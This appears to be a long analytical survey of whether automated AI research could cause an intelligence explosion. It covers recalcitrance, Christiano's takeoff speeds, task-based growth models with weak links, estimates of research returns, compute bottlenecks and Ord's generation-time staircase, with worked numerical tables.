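Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI works on itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to be lower for machines than for people.

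Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance may also rise with intelligence, because a system makes the easy improvements first. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If both are proportional to intelligence, they cancel and intelligence grows only linearly.

Benthall treats the exponential case as an explosion, but its E is 1, so it is only steady growth. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, an explosion requires recalcitrance to fall as the system improves. Recalcitrance fell in chips, where each researcher came to add far more transistors than before, but it rose in the American economy. We therefore can't use Bostrom's ratio to predict an explosion without knowing how recalcitrance changes.

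There is no unit for measuring this in intelligence itself, so Yudkowsky looks to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that better brains became drastically harder to make. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is also evidence about natural selection, which works very differently from engineering, and two steps are too few to show a trend.

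Benthall also argues for high recalcitrance from the nature of prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system that predicts by the rules of probability can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or collecting better data. Once its calculations are exact, they can't get more accurate, and its hardware limits how fast it can do them. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data. So beyond a certain point it needs new hardware or new data, and both have to come from outside.

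Benthall admits that his arguments are not decisive. The limits he describes are real, but he doesn't say how far away they are. If an AI could become a thousand times faster before it reached the hardware limit, the limit would come too late to ease worries about an explosion. His point about data is stronger, because an AI may have to wait for data such as the results of a five-year medical trial, however well it thinks.

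### Improvements from many sources

Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson roughly the view that one system's work on itself wouldn't matter much, because most improvements come from elsewhere, but he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed this. The world economy contains billions of people who invent things and sell them to each other, so on this view any single AI would contribute only a tiny part of progress in AI.

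Suppose a laboratory's own research produces 2% of the improvements it uses, and it buys or copies the rest. If its AI doubles the laboratory's research output, the flow of improvements rises by only 2%. To pull far ahead of the world, the laboratory would need its AI to replace nearly everything that others supply. But the same AI could also do research in all the other laboratories and companies. The feedback loop would then run through the whole economy, and progress could accelerate everywhere without any one project pulling far ahead.

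Hanson's scenarios mostly involved copies of human minds, and Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was counting minds when he should have considered how good they are. Yudkowsky thinks computing power would bring much higher returns if it went into faster, larger or better-designed minds, since no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. Hanson answered that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible.

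Hanson also objected that growth factors can reinforce each other in a loop without producing acceleration. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He wrote that if research brings low enough returns, a system that runs on its own output can even progress more slowly than one that doesn't. He also expected most AIs not to take off.

### Mediocre self-improvers come first

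In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano accepts that AI could greatly accelerate growth but doubts that it would do so without warning. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it, which will already speed up research. He expects world output to double within some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

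With the chip figures, E would be 0.8 if research effort didn't respond to technology, and 1.8 if effort rose in proportion to it. If a 1% improvement in technology raised effort by 0.5%, E would be 1.3 and each doubling would take about 81% as long as the last. So if AI takes over research gradually, people would notice doublings getting shorter well before the loop had fully closed.

Yudkowsky offers his comparison with the first nuclear reactor as an illustration, not as proof, but it fits this point better than he may have intended. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium in six-inch steps, and after each step the radiation rose and levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches. Because he understood the reaction, he correctly predicted that the radiation would keep climbing. Someone who knew only that it had always levelled off would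 have expected it to do so again.

The main objection to Christiano is that mediocre AI may have little visible effect. If research needs ten kinds of work and AI can do only nine, people still have to do the tenth, and progress might stay close to its old pace until AI can do that too. Economic output is also a late signal of what AI can do, since regulators or slow-moving companies could keep capable AI out of much of the economy for years.

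Supporters of a sudden jump also point to human evolution. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it's no surprise that this ability appeared late and then improved fast. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model useful, and they are unlikely to miss such a large gain for long.

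If Christiano is right, steady growth is good evidence that an explosion is not about to start, but weak evidence about later decades. But if one missing ability can hold back all the others, growth could stay steady until shortly before an explosion.

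## Why automation so far has left growth rates steady

One combine harvester does the work of dozens of people threshing grain by hand, and software now does most of what typists and travel agents used to do. Through more than a century of such changes, American output per head has kept growing at about 2% a year. Economists explain this with a model in which production requires many tasks. Machines speed up some of them enormously, but the tasks that people still do then limit total output. Research also consists of many tasks, so the same model applies to AI that does research.

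### A project of 100 hours

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work, and AI becomes able to do some of those hours instantly.

| Hours AI does | Hours left for people | Speed of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1× |
| 50 | 50 | 2× |
| 90 | 10 | 10× |
| 99 | 1 | 100× |
| 100 | 0 | No limit |

If AI does a share m of the work on a project, the project runs 1/(1 − m) times as fast, so most of the gain comes near full automation. In a 100-hour project, automating the first hour raises the speed by 1%, while automating the 99th doubles it.

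As AI gets faster, the time it takes to do its share of a project soon stops mattering. Suppose AI takes over 90 hours of a 100-hour project and people still do the other ten. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 hours. If later models are a hundred and then a thousand times as fast, it takes 10.9 hours and then 10.1. Each tenfold improvement in AI speeds up the project by less than the last, first 5.3-fold, then 1.7-fold, then 1.08-fold. The ten human hours rise from 10% of the project's total time to 53%, 92% and 99%.

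The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI does all the summarising, someone still has to pipette before anyone can write the next paper.

### Why the slow tasks take over the budget

Costs follow the same pattern as the hours in the example. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slowly improving services grows, a pattern known as Baumol's "cost disease". Food got so cheap that people spend less of their income on it, and the money goes to things that are still expensive to make.

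Computers show the same pattern. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

Charles Jones calls the slow but necessary tasks "weak links". Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

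Jones thinks growth could well accelerate beyond 2%, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this delay as the main message. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

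### How continuing automation can keep growth constant

The standard version of the model comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Output Y depends on the amount X of each task that people or machines complete:

Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

A is the general level of technology. Because ρ is negative, a shortage of one task lowers output more than a surplus of another raises it. Economists usually describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is 0, no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and when σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage.

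Take a σ of 0.5 and an economy where workers do one unit of every task, so output is 1. If machines then do half the tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises to 2. The workers who used to do those tasks can move to the other half and double the amount of each, which brings output to 4. In general, with L workers and unlimited machine output on a share m of the tasks, output is

A × L / (1 − m)^(1/(1−σ))

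With a σ of 0, this is the 1/(1 − m) of the 100-hour project.

Estimates of automation's effect are lower when they leave out the movement of workers to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did half of all paid work, which makes up about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 20% at a σ of 0.3. It would rise by 50% at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75. The calculation holds all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what the replaced workers would do next and any speedup in research. It is most useful for showing how much the gain depends on σ.

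Growth is constant in the model if machines take over the same fraction θ (theta) of the *remaining* human tasks each year. The number of workers per remaining task then grows at a rate θ, and output eventually grows at

θ/(1 − σ)

Suppose people start with 100 tasks and θ is 2%. Machines take over two tasks in the first year. After a century, people have about 13 tasks left and lose only about a quarter of a task a year, but the growth rate hasn't changed. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth settles at about 2%. Workers do a vanishing share of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because their tasks are the scarce ones.

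The formula comes surprisingly close to the American record. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. With their σ of 0.3, the formula gives growth of 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. They find that labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.

They also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred. Better machines would have kept lowering the cost of the tasks already automated, until those tasks made up almost none of the total cost and further improvements added little to productivity.

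But the measure of automation is shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. They call this step "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, other sources could account for nearly all the productivity growth. The 87% also falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

A more basic problem is that Aghion and colleagues assume θ stays constant without explaining why it would. They also assume that automation is the only form of technical progress. When they let machines improve as well, growth generally stops being steady. In one simulation, machines' share of income stays constant and growth speeds up, while in another, automation comes in thirty-year bursts with pauses between them. So the model can produce other histories as easily as it can reproduce 150 years of steady growth.

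The same reasoning applies when machines take over research tasks. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, technology grows at

(θ/(1 − σ) + n)/β

Automation therefore has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. With a θ of 1%, a σ of 0.5 and the β of 3.1 estimated for the American economy, it adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. The higher growth rate stays constant as long as θ does.

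### When automation causes explosive growth

How growth changes depends on whether automation stops, continues or finishes. For a σ below 1, Aghion and colleagues get these results:

| Extent of automation | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Machines take over some research tasks, then automation stops | A temporary speedup |
| Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Constant growth |
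| Machines do every task in producing goods | A growth rate that rises without limit, if technology keeps improving |
| Machines do every task in research | Infinite output in finite time, if β is below 1 |

When λ is 1, the last condition is the same as returns to research, r, being above 1. In the task model, the loop closes completely only when no essential task still needs a human.

Partial automation is enough if tasks can replace each other more easily. If σ is exactly 1, β is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks in both research and goods production, output becomes infinite in finite time as long as a 1% rise in the stock of ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. (The published proof contained a mistake, which the economist Phil Trammell found and repaired.) Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of σ between capital and labour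 that are mostly 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as an upper limit on the σ between tasks, because companies can also respond by automating more tasks.

Aghion and colleagues also distinguish an intelligence explosion from an economic one. An AI could improve itself without limit at mental tasks while output rose only modestly, because making things also requires physical work. Output would explode only if the AI also found ways to speed up the physical tasks, and some of these have firm limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics allow little further improvement.

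Incentives could also slow progress. If each invention needs a final step by human researchers, and AI makes new inventions arrive almost at once, every product would become obsolete before its inventor could profit from it. Companies would then stop paying for the human step. This argument assumes that research is done for private profit, so it applies less where governments pay for it.

### How fast human-only tasks disappear

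In the steady-growth case, θ is set outside the model. But better AI can presumably do more tasks, so θ should rise when AI improves faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this link into a model of AI research.

Tadepalli starts from a flaw in the Jones equation, which treats research effort as a single quantity. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, as the equation implies. He also doubts that many copies of a weaker AI could replace a capable one. He therefore distinguishes *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

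When AI technology improves by 1%, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ% and efficiency rises by η%. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. Research effort then runs into two ceilings. The human tasks set one, which rises by μ/(1 − σ)% for each 1% improvement in technology. The total supply of AI labour sets the other, which eventually rises by η%. In the long run, research effort follows whichever ceiling rises more slowly, so feedback strength approaches

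E = 1 + λ × (the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ)) − β

An explosion therefore requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

For an invented example, take a λ of 1, a β of 0.8, a σ of 0.5 and an η of 1:

| μ | Remaining human-only work that disappears with each doubling of technology | Long-run E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 24% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.2 |

Efficiency improves equally fast in every row, but whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the human-only work disappears. Beyond a μ of 0.5, faster automation no longer helps because AI labour is too scarce. The same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and a workforce that doesn't grow can't make up for ideas getting harder to find.

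In this model, people always keep some of the work, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough to keep research accelerating. In the 100-hour project, for example, the human part might fall from one hour to six minutes, then to 36 seconds. To rule out an explosion, sceptics therefore need to show that the human share will shrink slowly, not just that some human tasks will always remain.

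Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates AI capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He infers from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

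Dividing both kinds of progress by the growth of research staff gives a return for each, which has to be above 1:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. If that is right, the main obstacle is the supply of AI labour, and the last tasks left to humans matter less than sceptics think.

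The high return on capability, 3.45, depends heavily on σ and on how much research work consists of very long tasks. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, but his range goes down to 0. With a σ of 0 and the slowest rate of automation in his range, about 30% of the remaining work per doubling, the return falls to about 0.5, and there would be no explosion however cheap AI labour became.

METR's tasks may also be easier to automate than real research. An AI that can finish longer programming tasks won't necessarily be better at choosing which question to study. If such choices make up much of the remaining work, a longer horizon will remove less of it than Tadepalli estimates. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

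### Telling the two futures apart

Under the task model, sceptics who argue from steady growth no longer need the weak claim that better tools do little for progress. Tools could have produced nearly all past progress, and growth could still have stayed constant because the remaining human tasks limited its rate. This also explains why superhuman arithmetic caused no explosion. If the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate, growth could stay close to its old rate for a long time.

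But sceptics who accept the model can't assume that growth will continue at its past rate. When Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, and research speed up automation, growth accelerates for at least the next fifty years despite its steady past. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, but if the whole economy automates the way the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. The model therefore supports proponents' claim that growth will accelerate, though much more slowly than many of them expect.

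Much of the remaining dispute is about timing. In the fastest of Jones's scenarios, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30% by then. Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two groups disagree largely because economists see weak links as a serious constraint.

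Suppose that in one laboratory AI takes over ten more hours of the original 100-hour project every year, while in another it takes over a tenth of the remaining hours. The early years would not settle which pattern automation is following, because AI would take over ten hours in both laboratories in the first year, then ten in one and nine in the other in the second.

| Year | Ten hours a year: hours left | Speed | A tenth of what is left: hours left | Speed |
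|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1.1× | 90 | 1.1× |
| 3 | 70 | 1.4× | 73 | 1.4× |
| 5 | 50 | 2× | 59 | 1.7× |
| 8 | 20 | 5× | 43 | 2.3× |
| 9 | 10 | 10× | 39 | 2.6× |
| 10 | 0 | No limit | 35 | 2.9× |

The speeds are almost identical for three years. The best early sign is whether the fraction of remaining work that AI takes over each year is constant or rising. Measuring this requires a fixed list of tasks that researchers check repeatedly. By Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates, that fraction has fallen slightly since 2000 in American business as a whole but risen substantially in the software industry. For AI research, Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has taken over each one. But the company has published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks AI has yet to take over.

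GDP would be a poor guide to AI's impact even if it didn't lag. Coey (2025) points out that cost disease can keep total growth low while AI transforms large parts of the economy.

Spending inside AI laboratories would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, data and different uses of computing power. In Tadepalli's model, people's share of the effective cost of research rises towards 100% if human-only tasks limit progress, and falls towards zero if the supply of AI labour does. A rising share as AI got cheaper would therefore support the sceptics, while a falling share would count against their claim that the last human tasks limit progress. Even then, an explosion would still require efficiency to improve fast enough.

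A laboratory could also test σ directly by giving some teams ten times as much AI labour as others, with the same number of people and the same budget for experiments. If those teams got little more done, human tasks would be limiting them, and cheaper AI labour would not help much until AI could do those tasks too.

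## Whether automated AI research could sustain an acceleration

Suppose AI can do every task in AI research, but the laboratory never gets another chip. All further progress then has to come from software, such as better training methods, better data and better ways of running a finished model. Each improvement lets the same chips do more research, which produces further improvements. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research, r.

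In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months if the pattern continued.

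Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If each takes three times as many, r is about 0.6, and if each takes 1.5 times as many, r is about 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the second.

### Estimates of r for software

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) examined its progress from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in Elo rating into savings in computing time, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform.

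Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. But this shortcut works only under balanced growth, and Stockfish's progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to the whole series, allowing for random shocks and jumps, and found an r of only 0.83. Their values for λ and β (0.39 and 0.48) give an E of about 0.92 for a closed loop, so each doubling would take 6% longer than the last.

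They had much less data for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software. For each field they had one average rate of efficiency growth, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. One growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so they began with deliberately vague assumptions, under which r could be anywhere from 0.03 to 37, and used the growth rate to narrow the range.

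Tadepalli compares these results with later estimates, including those by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and by Ho and Whitfill (2025). His own estimate uses the computing power needed to run a language model at a given level of skill, which most affects how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. He divides the rate at which this requirement falls, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth rate of laboratory staff, about 2.4-fold a year.

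| Source | Software | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logical conditions | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
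| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges lie entirely above 1. One of these, for solvers of logical conditions, rests on a very rough growth rate. Erdil and colleagues based that rate on another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware had doubled every two years.

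In a Forethought report, Eth and Davidson estimate that r for AI software is about 1 to 4. They start from the 1.4 for image recognition in the table, so their estimate is not independent of it. They also consider algorithms of all kinds, whose median efficiency grew by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. They then adjust for gains that measures of training efficiency leave out. Techniques applied after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and entirely new capabilities might double it again. Adjusting r upward for these gains is reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is mostly guesswork.

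Better measurements of efficiency would help most. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates of its growth differ by a factor of about ten. In his simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Researchers and computing power grew together

Nearly all these estimates attribute software progress to people. But AI companies were buying far more chips while they hired, and researchers used many of those chips for experiments. If much of the progress came from the additional chips, r for the researchers alone is lower than estimated.

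Tadepalli's figures illustrate how much r depends on whether research effort includes computing power as well as staff. With continuous compounding, efficiency grew by 92% a year and staff by 86%, and dividing the first by the second gives his r of 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, or 119% with continuous compounding, and that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff therefore count for a third of research effort and computing power for two thirds, effort grew by 108% a year and r falls to 0.85.

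If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips and better software speeds up only the thinking, only a third of research effort benefits, and the effective r is 0.28. If better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs in the same proportion, all of the effort benefits, and r stays at 0.85. The same history is therefore compatible with values of 0.28, 0.85 and 1.07, depending on what computing power contributed and whether better software can replace it.

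More years of data wouldn't necessarily settle this. When two inputs both grow exponentially, statistical analysis can't separate their effects on progress. Erdil and colleagues found a similar problem in the US economic data that Bloom and colleagues had used. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 annual figures provided only about as much information as three for estimating λ and β separately. They couldn't even rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. A company could learn more by changing only one input, for example by giving some research teams more chips but no more people.

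### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily thinking can replace experiments. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and the computing power used for research.

If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to be above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes later ones so much easier that even a fixed team of humans could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

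One estimate uses figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers should be good substitutes. This method gives an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2.58.

But an experiment near the frontier needs far more computing power than it used to, because frontier models have grown. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its raw computing power. Larger models raised the price of each experiment faster than wages rose, yet companies kept paying for experiments. This suggests that researchers can't easily do without them, and Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible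 in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

If thinking and computing power start with equal weight and AI then supplies a thousand times as much thinking, research effort rises about 330-fold with a σ of 2.58 and not at all with a σ of zero.

Both versions have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing at every company. In the second version, this makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate is a poor guide to what happens when that number changes. The one-third figure comes from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of R&D computing went to experiments and 10% to final training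 runs. The exact share wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but with estimates so far apart, nobody can be confident that it did.

If raw computing power were the right measure, as the first version assumes, adding the size of frontier models to the analysis should have left σ about the same. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to roughly zero, so the data don't establish whether experiments are a bottleneck.

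Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to get more out of the same chips. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. These savings would help, but some can happen only once.

Learning more from small experiments could have a larger effect. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If better AI could keep shrinking the experiments it needs, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that this ability to extrapolate stays constant, so their pessimistic version could be wrong even if its σ is right. But some methods might work in small models and fail in large ones, and finding that out would still require large experiments.

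Because hardware would no longer be growing, Forethought lowers its range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The threshold of 1 is then in the middle of the range instead of at the bottom.

### Improvements that need larger models, and data

Some algorithms bring much larger gains in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the efficiency of pretraining, the long first phase of training, improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on companies training ever larger models.

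This could make a big difference to r. Dividing the frontier rate by the growth of laboratory staff gives about 1.07, while dividing the small-scale rate gives 0.47. An AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would still train large models, so the lower figure is probably too pessimistic. But it could no longer get the extra gain that comes from using an existing algorithm in a larger model. Eth and Davidson add that growing hardware may have kept creating new problems with easy solutions, because nobody had designed algorithms for models of that size before.

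Researchers who stayed at one scale would also avoid having to fix algorithms that stop working as models grow. As Whitfill and Wu note, an algorithm that works well for a model the size of GPT-2 may work badly for one the size of GPT-4, so part of the research on growing models goes into such repairs. Researchers at a fixed scale would probably still lose more than they gained, given the measured difference between small and large models, but that comparison covers only pretraining.

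Data could become a bottleneck too, as Benthall argued. Ord points out that much recent progress came from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Performance may level off on tasks it can't check, such as judging whether a business strategy will work in five years. On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

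A shortage of data may limit AI research less than most other work. A computer can time a piece of code or measure how well a small model predicts text, and every attempt produces new training data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to keep going. AI's ability to make training more efficient could improve at an accelerating rate while its ability to run a company or treat a patient improved slowly for lack of good data.

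Some of the most important choices in AI research are hard to check. A laboratory can find out within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may need months to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. If progress depends mainly on such choices, a shortage of data could slow the feedback loop.

### Loops through revenue and chips

So far the stock of chips has been fixed. In reality, better AI earns money, and the money buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed a general model of such economic loops, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI companies. In this version, three routes contribute to an acceleration:

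- Better AI does more research, which improves the software.
- Better AI raises revenue, which pays for more training computing and data, and these improve AI directly.
- Better AI raises revenue, which pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, and these improve the software.

Progress accelerates by itself if the three contributions add up to more than 1. No single one of them has to be above 1.

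As an invented example, suppose the software route contributes 0.7, which is too little for an explosion on fixed hardware. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in AI raises revenue by 0.3%, and that spending on chips and data rises in proportion. If 1% more training computing and data improves AI by 0.7%, the second route adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If 1% more computing for research eventually improves AI by 0.6%, the third adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The total is 1.09, so progress accelerates, even though it would have faded with the software route alone.

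An r below 1 for software research therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Growth in training compute could be enough, even without better algorithms, if each generation of models earned enough to pay for a much larger one.

These economic loops are slower, however. A laboratory can install better software in minutes, while a new chip factory takes years to build. One company with rising revenue can immediately outbid its rivals for chips, but if all of them have more money and the factories can't make more chips, much of the money only raises the price. The total of 1.09 means that growth will eventually speed up, but it doesn't determine whether that will take months or decades. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

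### How long it takes to go round the loop

Chip factories are an extreme case of a limit on every feedback loop: the time it takes to go round once, which Ord calls the generation time. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI, redesigning the software around a finished model may take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

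The equation dA/dt = kA^E leaves out this delay, because each improvement in it starts helping at once. Ord replaces the smooth curve with a staircase:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here A(n) is the level of AI after n trips round the loop, and f is the improvement made on the next trip. The steps can differ in length as well as height. In one of the two staircases below, every step takes six months, but the improvements grow rapidly, with AI first becoming 2 times better, then 4 times, then 8 times, and so on. In the other, every step adds only 1 to the level, but takes half as long as the one before.

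| Steps | Fixed steps: time | Fixed steps: level | Halving steps: time | Halving steps: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 2 | 6 months | 2 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 | 9 months | 3 |
| 3 | 18 months | 64 | 10.5 months | 4 |
| 4 | 24 months | 1,024 | 11.3 months | 5 |
| 5 | 30 months | 32,768 | 11.6 months | 6 |
| 20 | 10 years | More than 10^63 | 30 seconds short of a year | 21 |

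If every step takes the same time, AI's level outgrows any exponential curve but never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. If each step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into one year. The level then passes every finite number before the year ends, though it is still only 21 with half a minute left.

Ord proves that this kind of growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of all the steps add up to a finite total and the level rises without a ceiling. It is not enough for each step to be shorter than the last. If the steps take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, though so slowly that the first million take about 14 years.

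The first condition is very hard to meet in practice, since a laboratory would have to keep cutting the time for each round towards zero. Eth and Davidson discuss one way to start. If software makes training 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could make a two-month training run three times shorter and still train a model with ten times the effective computing power. The next round would then start sooner, but the laboratory gives up some capability each time it does this. Ord expects the time for each round to reach a minimum eventually.

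He thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would be exponential while humans do the research, then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time can't fall any further, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, until AI approaches some limit and levels off. If each generation improves AI by 20%, for instance, AI improves by 44% a year when a generation takes six months and almost ninefold a year when it takes one month.

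This weakens forecasts of infinity much more than forecasts of an explosion. The staircase with fixed steps never meets the condition for infinity, yet it reaches a thousand times its starting level after two years. The halving staircase meets the condition but would look unimpressive until the last moments. The practical questions are how much each round improves AI, how short the rounds can get and how many of them come before the limit.

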